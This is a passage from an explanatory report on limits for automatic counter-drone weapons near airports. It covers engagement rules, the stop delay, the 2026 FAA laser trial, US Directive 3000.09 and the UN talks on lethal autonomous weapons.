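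Deveraux (2026) argues in *A Human-Centric Framework* that planning by a trained and certified staff can supply the human judgement needed to launch an autonomous weapon. Deveraux also warns against reserving the launch decision for officers more senior than necessary.

Limits on what a weapon may fire at have to be based on things its sensors and software can measure, such as speed, height and size, rather than on intent. For example, a ship's gun could be allowed to fire only at objects flying faster than 200 metres per second and lower than 50 metres. It could still stop most anti-ship missiles, and few civilian aircraft fly that fast and that low.

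Restricting a weapon to a sector and a height band can help where a time limit does not. In the earlier example, the laser beside a busy airport would encounter five aircraft in ten minutes of automatic mode. If only one aircraft in ten crosses the permitted sector, and only one in ten of those is low enough, the expected number falls to 0.05, or one aircraft in every 20 activations. The sector has to exclude the approach to the runway, because aircraft there fly as low as drones.

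Evidence of hostility is the hardest limit to write down. On 25 August 2026, troops on the Mexican border used a laser to stop three drones. *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the task force judged a drone hostile because it directly supported activities that physically threatened US personnel. Someone had to connect the drone with events on the ground, because a radar track alone does not show that connection.

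### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air defence crews also work under standing orders that set how much evidence they need before firing. The table follows the definitions for small drones in the National Academies' *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (CUAS) Capability for Battalion-and-Below Operations* (2018).

| Order | The crew may fire | A drone that nobody has identified |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a higher authority's order | Safe unless it attacks |
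| Weapons tight | Only at drones recognised as hostile | Safe |
| Weapons free | At any drone not positively recognised as friendly | A permitted target |

In automatic mode, these orders become conditions in the software. Under weapons tight, the system can fire only on tracks labelled "hostile", while under weapons free it can fire on any track not labelled "friendly". A friendly drone with a broken transponder should therefore be safe under weapons tight but could be shot down under weapons free.

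If the software treats a missing reply as a sign of hostility, a system under a weapons tight order fires much as it would under weapons free. A commander who gives that order needs to know what the software counts as evidence of hostility.

### Stop delay

During the stop delay, before a person's order to halt takes effect, a system that has made one wrong engagement can make about this many more:

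further engagements ≈ number of weapons × stop delay ÷ time per target

Suppose a person needs 10 seconds after the first wrong engagement to notice the error and halt the system. In that time, a laser that takes five seconds per target engages about two more targets, and ten such lasers engage about 20. A microwave burst has by then already struck everything in its beam, so stopping the weapon can only prevent further bursts.

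The further engagements are not all wrong if the error affects a single track, but they may well all be wrong if the software has mistaken a common model of drone for a hostile one. The same delay is also more serious with a faster weapon, which can engage more targets in that time. A 300-kilowatt laser that takes 2.3 seconds per target would make about four further engagements in 10 seconds.

A limit on the number of engagements restricts the harm an error can do, even if nobody notices the error. If the system must pause after three engagements, it can hit at most three wrong objects before a person looks again. With ten lasers, the software has to count each engagement when it starts, because if it counted only finished ones, all ten could be firing at wrong targets before the count reached one.

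In the earlier raid, one laser had 37.5 seconds to fire and stopped seven drones. With a five-second pause after every three engagements, it would have stopped six. The operator can avoid this loss by approving the next three engagements while the laser is still working on the current three. The laser then stops only if the operator objects, freezes or falls behind.

Different weapons therefore need different limits:

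| Weapon | Most useful limits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One laser | Approval of each shot, or a pause after a few | A person can usually keep up |
| Several lasers | One shared count of engagements | Errors multiply faster than a person can react |
| Microwave weapon | Rules on what may be in the beam; a person releases each burst | Stopping comes too late |
| Close-in gun | Blocked directions, a minimum speed, minutes of automatic mode | Nobody can stop the first burst |
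| Interceptor missile | Authority by type of threat; a command to abort | The flight may leave time to save the first target |

### Keeping the beam away from airliners

A height limit on targets does not limit how high the beam goes. If a laser on the ground aims at a drone 500 metres away and 100 metres up, its beam rises one metre in every five. Ten kilometres away, the beam is two kilometres high, where an airliner may be descending.

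The Pentagon and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested a safeguard against this at White Sands on 7 and 8 March 2026. The FAA had suddenly closed airspace in Texas twice in the previous month because of the military's lasers (Fortune, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test.

Testers fired the laser at the fuselage of a Boeing 767 on the ground. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said that up to eight seconds of firing at the laser's maximum effective range caused no structural damage. On the second day, the testers flew aircraft behind simulated targets to show that the laser would not fire when it detected ADS-B, the position signal that commercial aircraft broadcast. AeroVironment, which makes the laser, says the weapon also shuts off if its pre-fire checklist is incomplete,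 according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon and FAA have successful counterdrone laser trial run* (2026).

The most persuasive result was unplanned. The laser was tracking a target without firing when it shut down, and the testers did not know why. An airliner or other aircraft bound for Albuquerque, far beyond the laser's reach, had come within about one degree of the line to the target.

The trial led to a finding of minimal risk to air traffic, which the FAA (2026) announced in April. The agencies have not released the full results, and DefenseScoop could not establish whether the trial covered every system an aircraft depends on. The reported damage result is also for the range at which the beam is weakest. At half that range, the beam's spot would cover at most a quarter of the area, so the metal would receive at least four times as much power per square centimetre.

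The shut-off protects an aircraft behind the target if the aircraft broadcasts its position. It would not have prevented either of the Texas incidents, because the doubt in both was about the target.

It can also stop the laser unnecessarily. One degree spans about 90 metres at a distance of five kilometres and 1.7 kilometres at a distance of 100 kilometres. An airliner crossing at 70 metres per second would stop the laser for little more than a second at five kilometres and for 25 seconds at 100 kilometres, where the beam could not harm it. Designers could avoid most of the long stoppages by having the software ignore aircraft beyond the distance at which the beam is dangerous. A microwave beam tens of degrees wide is a harder problem, because near a busy airport some aircraft would be in front of it much of the time.

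Closing airspace in advance also helps with identification, because fewer harmless objects come near the base. Overseas, a US air base can have a defence zone with fixed procedures for entry, exit and identification. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) compares this zone to the airspace that the FAA prohibits or restricts at home. A submarine base in Washington State has had such airspace since 2005 and one in Georgia since 2006, and an aircraft's entry into either area alerts the security force. Beside an airport, the FAA can close some of the airspace but not the path to the runway.

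The U.S. Air Force warns that coordination between agencies can delay a response unless commanders plan for it. The U.S. government has since done some of that coordination in advance. Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026) describes the April agreement as allowing pre-approved use under defined conditions and reducing the need for emergency airspace closures. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) also mentions a temporary flight restriction along the southern border.

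On 9 November, five departments signed a wider agreement. The FAA will assess the risks of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace itself if it wants more protection, according to Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*. The departments did not publish the text, so outsiders cannot tell whose decision stands if a commander and the FAA disagree during an attack.

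### Rules for a base beside an airport

Consider an invented base with one laser and one microwave weapon. The airport's runway lies to the south. The commander might write these rules:

| Setting | Rule |
|---|---|
| Standing order | Weapons hold on ordinary days, weapons tight during an attack, never weapons free |
| Authority | The certified duty officer for small drones; regional headquarters for anything that may carry people |
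| Airspace for automatic fire | North of the base, below 120 metres, within two kilometres |
| Duration | Ten minutes, unless the officer renews it |
| Evidence | A course towards a protected building and a camera match with the attackers' drones; a missing transponder reply counts for nothing |
| Civilian flights | No shot at a drone that matches the airport's list of planned flights |
| Beam | The laser holds fire if an aircraft it could harm comes within one degree |
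| Pause | After two engagements, until the officer renews |
| Microwave weapon | Never automatic; the officer releases each burst after the airport confirms that the beam is clear of aircraft |
| Stopping | The officer or the airport controller can stop the laser; if their link fails, each shot needs approval |

Now suppose drones attack from the north, and the officer switches the laser to automatic. The base also jams the attackers' radio links, which cuts off two survey drones working nearby. Both head straight for home across the base, and the software labels them hostile.

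The limits on size, height and sector do not protect the survey drones, which are small, low and in the north. The evidence rule does not protect them either, because both are heading for the fuel store and are the same popular model that the attackers use. The airport's list places the survey over a field three kilometres away, so the software finds no match. When an airliner passes behind the first drone, the laser waits a second, then burns through the drone.

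The laser has already destroyed one real attacker, so this is its second engagement and it has to pause. Without the pause, it could have engaged two more targets in the 10 seconds it takes to stop it, and the second survey drone would probably have been one of them. During the pause, the officer asks the airport controller about the second drone over an open line, learns of the survey, and marks the drone as friendly before renewing automatic fire.

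The base has wrongly destroyed one drone, and nobody is hurt. If the call took 10 seconds, an attacker flying at 40 metres per second came 400 metres closer, and the laser lost the time it needed for two shots. A microwave burst released without the call could have brought down both survey drones at once.

Afterwards, the commander should change the rules so that they don't rely on a drone's model, which is poor evidence of who owns it, and so that the airport's list includes the routes drones take when they lose contact.

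### Testing, training and logs

US policy requires autonomous weapons to work in "realistic operational environments" and against opponents who adapt, according to Deveraux. Testers could disconnect the weapon, run the automatic mode beside an airport, and count how often it would have fired at something harmless.

If it never did so in a month, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about one wrong shot in ten days of continuous running. For a single ten-minute activation, the chance of a wrong shot would be below about one in 1,400. The figure holds only if traffic during an attack resembles traffic during the test, and the survey drones show why it may not. Testers therefore also need mock raids in which friendly drones fly among the attackers, the base jams radio links and some transponders fail.

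The March trial included threat, friendly and unknown aircraft, but a desert missile range has far less air traffic than an airport. The pilot program at five US bases may provide better evidence. A task force spokesman told Scoles that operators there will report on how the systems perform, and that the program will help shape doctrine, training and coordination with the FAA.

The U.S. Air Force already requires its counter-drone operators to pass a set of critical tasks before they qualify, with separate courses for different types of system. Deveraux would also certify the staff who plan the use of autonomous weapons. That makes sense for weapons that depend on limits set in advance, because a planner who draws the wrong sector can cause more wrong shots than an operator who misreads one track.

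Crews also need to practise stopping the weapon. Trainers could insert a false track without warning and time how long the crew takes to halt the system. If the crew usually takes 25 seconds rather than 10, the commander can lower the number of engagements allowed before the weapon pauses.

Investigators can learn from an error only if the system has recorded what the crew saw. A useful log would store every track and label, the evidence behind each label, the limits in force, and the time of each order. Deveraux proposes fixed procedures for investigating unintended engagements and a shared database of mishaps like the one the US military keeps for aviation safety. If the database also included near misses and the harmless objects the system left alone, investigators could use it to calculate error rates, which they can't do from the published accidents alone.

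### Will the limits hold in an attack?

Limits can weaken a defence, and an attacker who learns them can exploit them. Drones could fly at 150 metres to stay above the height band, or approach from the runway side. Two cheap decoys could use up the permitted engagements just before the real attack. A drone could also line up with a landing airliner so that the laser does not fire.

Most of these tricks only defeat automatic fire. A person can still approve a shot outside the limits, and a base with one laser may lose nothing by waiting for approval, because the laser is usually slower than the operator. The loss is greater with several lasers or against fast missiles. A commander can reduce the loss by keeping the settings secret and changing them often. The airliner trick is different because the laser should not be fired even if a person approves the shot, so the base needs another weapon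 or a second laser at a different angle.

Some evidence suggests that making decisions early need not weaken a force. CNA (2018), a US military research centre, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. From 2009 the coalition did more of the work during planning, for example by watching an area to learn what normal civilian life looked like there. The available data suggest that civilian casualties fell with no apparent loss of mission effectiveness. But those forces could often choose when to attack, which an air defence cannot.

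A closer comparison is the border laser, which the US Army says has destroyed 11 aircraft and cut drone activity by 75 per cent (Ryan, 2026, *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*). A laser can evidently be useful in airspace shared with civil aviation, but a large raid could involve far more than 11 aircraft, so these engagements did little to test its limits.

Once a unit is under attack, *ATP 3-01.8*, a US Army manual on air defence techniques, puts the right of self-defence above every other rule on firing. A crew that fires outside its sector at an incoming drone may therefore be following doctrine.

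Recent US policy also gives commanders more discretion. The Department of War's fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* explains that guidance signed in December 2025 deliberately avoids "overly prescriptive engagement criteria". The guidance lets commanders defend beyond the fence of a base, and it gave them 60 days to write their own procedures. A base beside an airport can therefore adopt stricter rules than one in a desert, but the fact sheet does not require it to.

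Earlier limits have a mixed record. In 2003, a misunderstood order undid the standby arrangement that kept Patriot from firing automatically. The Air Force's later ban on firing without permission held, but it largely took the crews out of the fighting. There is no public count of how often commanders widen a sector or extend a time limit during an attack.

A limit built into the weapon is harder to drop in a hurry than one written in an order. Engineers could block the laser from pointing towards the runway approach and require two people to remove the block. But if the block is in the wrong place, people on the base may die because the laser cannot fire. Such blocks are best kept for the few directions where a mistaken shot could bring down an airliner, leaving the duty officer free to change the time limit and the number of engagements as the attack develops.

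## What law and military policy require

In an armed conflict, the laws of war bind the people who use an automatic air defence, just as they bind a soldier with a rifle. Few rules deal specifically with autonomy. The US military has a policy on it for its own forces. In September 2026, a United Nations expert group agreed on a text that could become an international instrument but so far binds nobody.

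### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Many of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye have not joined it, though the United States accepts many of its rules as customary law. The protocol defines attacks as violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so its three main rules cover shooting down a drone as well as bombing a bridge:

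- Distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

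These duties fall on states and people, "not on machines", in the words of a draft by the UN expert group (GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025)). If a weapon will fire without anyone judging the target, someone has to make these judgements before switching it on.

What is feasible depends on the time available. A crew with ten seconds can check less than one with ten minutes. But if the base had months to arrange a link to the airport's traffic data, the ten-second limit is a poor excuse for not having the link.

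The laws of war apply only in armed conflict. Staff at a base in their own country who bring down a stray drone in peacetime act under domestic law, which is usually less tolerant of mistakes.

### Why a missile is an easier target than a person

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants autonomous weapons to be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. The bus is a lawful target only while the army uses it, and a weapon that acts on old information may strike it after that use has ended. A missile in flight remains a military object throughout and carries nobody, and over open sea its wreckage is unlikely to hurt anyone, so a ship's gun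 that fires at it automatically seldom raises a problem of distinction or proportionality.

Autonomous weapons are much harder to use lawfully when the targets are people. A soldier who is badly wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and a weapon would have to recognise this from the soldier's behaviour. The International Committee of the Red Cross finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

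Small drones are harder to classify as targets than missiles or people. A long-range attack drone is built for war, but a shop-bought quadcopter becomes military only when someone uses it for military purposes, and a civilian may be surveying a field nearby with the same model. The ICRC's limit would clearly allow a ship's gun to fire by itself at missiles, but it might not allow a base's laser to fire by itself at quadcopters, which are among the targets armies are buying lasers to stop. A lawyer could argue that a quadcopter becomes military by nature when a bomb is attached, but the software would then have to detect the bomb.

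### Over a city, near airliners and among civilian electronics

When a drone is shot down over a city, the wreckage can kill people on the ground. Suppose a drone carrying explosives crosses a district of flats on its way to an ammunition store, and shooting it down there has a one-in-ten chance of killing two residents, or 0.2 deaths on average. Few commanders would call that excessive if the drone would otherwise blow up the store, but it might be excessive if the drone were heading for an empty hangar. The law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. A commander who uses an automatic mode has to make that judgement in advance and choose the system's settings accordingly.

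Precautions may also require the defence to wait. If the drone will be over a river in five seconds and the laser can still stop it there, the crew should hold fire until then. A weapon in automatic mode will wait only if someone has given it a map of where wreckage may fall.

Near an airport, the main problem is doubt about whether a target is civilian. When attackers are unsure, the protocol requires them to presume that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used by civilians is not serving the enemy. Wherever civilian aircraft fly, this presumption is hard to reconcile with an order to fire at anything not recognised as friendly, or with software that treats a silent transponder as a sign of hostility.

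A 1995 protocol on laser weapons bans those designed to blind people permanently. It does not ban lasers that burn drones, but it requires users to take all feasible precautions against blinding anyone, including a pilot behind the target.

When a microwave beam reaches the ground, any damage it does to phones, vehicles and medical equipment counts as harm to civilians. It is less clear whether a temporary loss of function also counts, and lawyers already disagree about this for cyberattacks. A ventilator with burnt-out circuits is plainly damaged. If the ventilator stopped for only a minute and the patient died as a result, the death would still count.

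The commander also has to estimate this harm before firing. The UN group's December 2025 draft would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. A commander can hardly make that estimate for a city without measurements of what a pulse does to common devices at different distances, though the lack of them matters much less over an empty sea.

A laser operator can still meet the duty to call off an attack while the beam is heating the target, but an operator using a microwave burst has to do all the checking before firing.

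### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to build these weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Officials who review a weapon look at planning as well as use, so a commander may exercise some of the judgement before the weapon is switched on.

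The weapon must also finish its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Operators must have a display they can readily understand and a clear way to switch functions off.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised weapons from these approvals if they defend staffed bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and target only equipment, not people. Exempt weapons still go through testing, legal review and ordinary procurement, and officials must document why the exemption applies.

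The weapons discussed so far would probably fall under the directive as follows:

| Weapon and mode | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laser that fires only with approval | No | Semi-autonomous, if it has no automatic mode |
| Close-in gun on a crewed ship, automatic | No | Supervised defence against time-critical attacks |
| Microwave weapon fired at one swarm that the operator picked | No | The operator has selected a specific group of targets |
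| Microwave weapon, automatic | Unclear | An operator cannot interrupt a burst |
| Automatic weapon aimed at people | Yes | The exemptions for automatic weapons cover only equipment |

It is unclear whether the automatic microwave weapon counts as supervised under the directive, because operators must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" and a single burst may not allow that. The weapon might still be exempt from review under another exemption, for non-lethal and non-kinetic force against equipment, which does not require an operator to supervise it. The directive gives no examples, so it does not settle whether a microwave weapon counts as non-lethal when its pulse may be harmless to people but the falling drone can injure them.

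The phrase "time-critical or saturation" also limits the exemption. Commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside the conditions of its exemption without specific approval. A single slow drone that leaves the crew two minutes to decide is not a saturation attack and is not obviously time-critical, so firing at it automatically is difficult to justify under the exemption. But the directive sets no threshold in seconds or number of targets, so whether the exemption covers such a case depends on who interprets it.

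In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review altogether.

Britain and NATO use similar phrases, which leave as much to interpretation as the American one. Britain's military rules call for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website.

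### The 2026 revision and the counter-drone memos

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered the secretary of defense to issue a new version within 90 days and to review it every year. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memorandum as a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails on military AI.

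The update was still pending on 24 July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have been published by early December. The 2023 wording is therefore the best available guide, although the Pentagon may have changed it without publishing the new text.

CSIS argues that the new version should also treat targeting software as part of the weapon, because it now combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike. This would suit air defence, where the gun or laser is often the simplest part of the system and most errors start in target identification.

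Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has sped up the approval of counter-drone weapons. In a memo of 28 September, he told reviewers to treat delays to counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). He also ordered a review of how units get permission to use radio frequencies, and a single approval process meant to clear tested software in days or weeks instead of months. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force is to keep a shared store of hazard assessments, which could save bases from repeating the same safety work.

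Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's chief lawyer through the task force's legal adviser. The new version also drops a sentence about a deputy general counsel helping to coordinate a fielding review.

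The memos do not abolish legal or safety reviews, and people can die if slow approvals leave a base undefended when drones arrive. However, the reporting rule creates a record only when an official refuses a weapon, so approving one too early leaves no record until something goes wrong. Requiring reports of wrong shots and near misses too would give reviewers a reason to weigh the risks of both delay and premature approval. The memos concern buying and fielding weapons, and neither of Vincent's accounts mentions a change to Directive 3000.09.

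### How the UN text defines an autonomous weapon

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. It adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

The report's definition covers weapons and technical components "operating together" that are capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by the person operating them. The engagement must be of a kind that results in loss of life. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the definition a mixed success. It differs from the December 2025 draft in several ways:

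| Point | December 2025 draft | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" |
| Loss of life | Not part of the main definition | Part of the main definition, as something the system is capable of |
| Targets set by people | Setting target parameters does not exclude a weapon | The same for a class of targets, but not for a specific group chosen by the personnel |
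| Exclusions | Possible later for certain types of system | Still open to future understandings |

Shortly before the adoption, the chair stated for the record how the group read the definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them.

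On the chair's reading, the definition probably covers existing air defences. Phalanx in automatic mode fits the wording, since its shells can kill people even though the crew means to hit a missile. The reading includes no exemption for defensive use, and it seems to make the chosen mode irrelevant, since a Patriot battery waiting for approval is still capable of firing automatically. A microwave weapon is harder to classify, because disabling a small drone kills nobody directly, but the same pulse might bring down a helicopter.

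The chair also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group that people have picked, such as a particular formation. If an operator selects one approaching swarm and the weapon fires only at that swarm, the engagement appears to fall outside the definition, even if the swarm has 50 drones. If the commander instead permits fire at anything fast and low, the software chooses the targets and the weapon meets the definition. The US directive makes almost the same distinction, and neither text requires the operator to have looked at each drone.

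States could still exclude some air defences in later talks. The December draft expressly left room to exclude certain types of system, and Türkiye's delegation noted that the final definition does not prejudge future understandings. Excluding every defensive system would exempt most of the weapons that have long fired automatically. A narrower exclusion, for supervised weapons that fire only at missiles, would be easier to justify.

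The change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" could matter for networked defences. The chair said that the meaning stayed the same, but EJIL: Talk! doubts this. Under the old wording, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording could take in sensors that contribute only incidentally to an engagement, and might make them subject to legal review as parts of a weapon. For example, an airport's radar might count as part of a nearby laser weapon if the airport shares its radar picture so that the laser avoids airliners.

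### What happened to the limits on use

The December draft also lists measures for keeping human control. States should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage by itself, the number of engagements, and the duration and geographical scope of its operation. People must be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner, or it must be able to deactivate or destroy itself. Without human intervention, the weapon may not significantly change its own mission parameters, for example by learning during the mission.

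The invented base beside an airport would meet these conditions, with its ten-minute limit, its northern sector and its pause after two engagements. A much looser defence might meet them too, because the draft contains no numbers. For example, an automatic mode that ran for a month would still have a limited duration. The meaning of "timely" would also have to differ by weapon, because a faster weapon does more harm during the same delay in stopping it.

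The draft would also have confined the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, which the ICRC reads as objects that are military by nature. The July 2026 draft no longer contained that limit, and the ICRC asked the group to restore it. It also urged states to keep the remaining detailed measures on human control.

More changes came in the final week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria told a meeting in September that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. In the same record, the chair says the final text requires human judgement and control and specifies how people are to exercise them. He does not list the four limits on targets, time, area and engagements, so his summary does not show whether the December wording survived.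 Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report fell short of the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### What the Red Cross and the states want

The ICRC and many states want a binding treaty. The ICRC wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Neither proposal would stop a ship from firing automatically at missiles. By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort at the November conference. Supporters of a treaty argue that governments did not write the existing laws of war with automated targeting in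 mind, and that without common rules each country will interpret those laws differently.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations objected that the proposed phrase was too weak to protect civilians. Varella works for a peace organisation that wants these weapons prohibited.

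The American wording is defensible. Nobody can control a close-in gun shot by shot, but a captain can use judgement and care in deciding when to switch it on. Under the laws of war, commanders are already judged on what they knew at the time, not on what an inquiry discovers later.

"Good faith" is the weak part of the phrase, because a person can act honestly without any real means of checking a target. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 believed the software's classification, so they would probably meet a standard of good faith. A standard of control would also require training and equipment that allowed them to question the software, and Patriot's failures began with shortcomings in these. "Care" might cover some of this if states agreed that it includes training and testing, but the phrase alone doesn't establish that.

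Russia accepts that human control is important for obeying the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It sees no convincing reason for new restrictions and argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. That may be true of weapons that identify targets better than crews do, but the error rates needed to judge this for air defences are missing. If each state sets its own standard, other states cannot easily check whether it complies.

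Türkiye joined the consensus with a long list of reservations. It reads "must" in the text as restating a state's existing duties, and it opposes using the report as a basis for a binding treaty. In its view, references to control do not require constant direct human control, and a weapon may act by itself within limits a person has authorised beforehand, including for self-protection. Most air defences with an automatic mode could meet that standard. Pakistan had argued in March that states should judge the safeguards by whether they deal with today's weapons, rather than by whether the words already appear in the law.

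Given these readings, states agree on less than the word "consensus" suggests. Two states can accept the same sentence about control even if one thinks it creates a new duty and the other thinks it changes nothing.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. Opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers stopped them from authorising treaty negotiations, according to Jurist, a legal news service. On 21 November they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide only after that whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

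Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. The coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but under the convention a majority cannot overrule the other states.

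The new mandate requires the group to draft an instrument rather than only hold more discussions. But any state can block a limit on the duration or number of engagements, and even one that accepts the limit can later insist that the text stay voluntary. Each country will therefore apply the existing laws of war and its own policy until at least the end of 2028. By then, US Army crews may have been using their first production lasers for more than a year.
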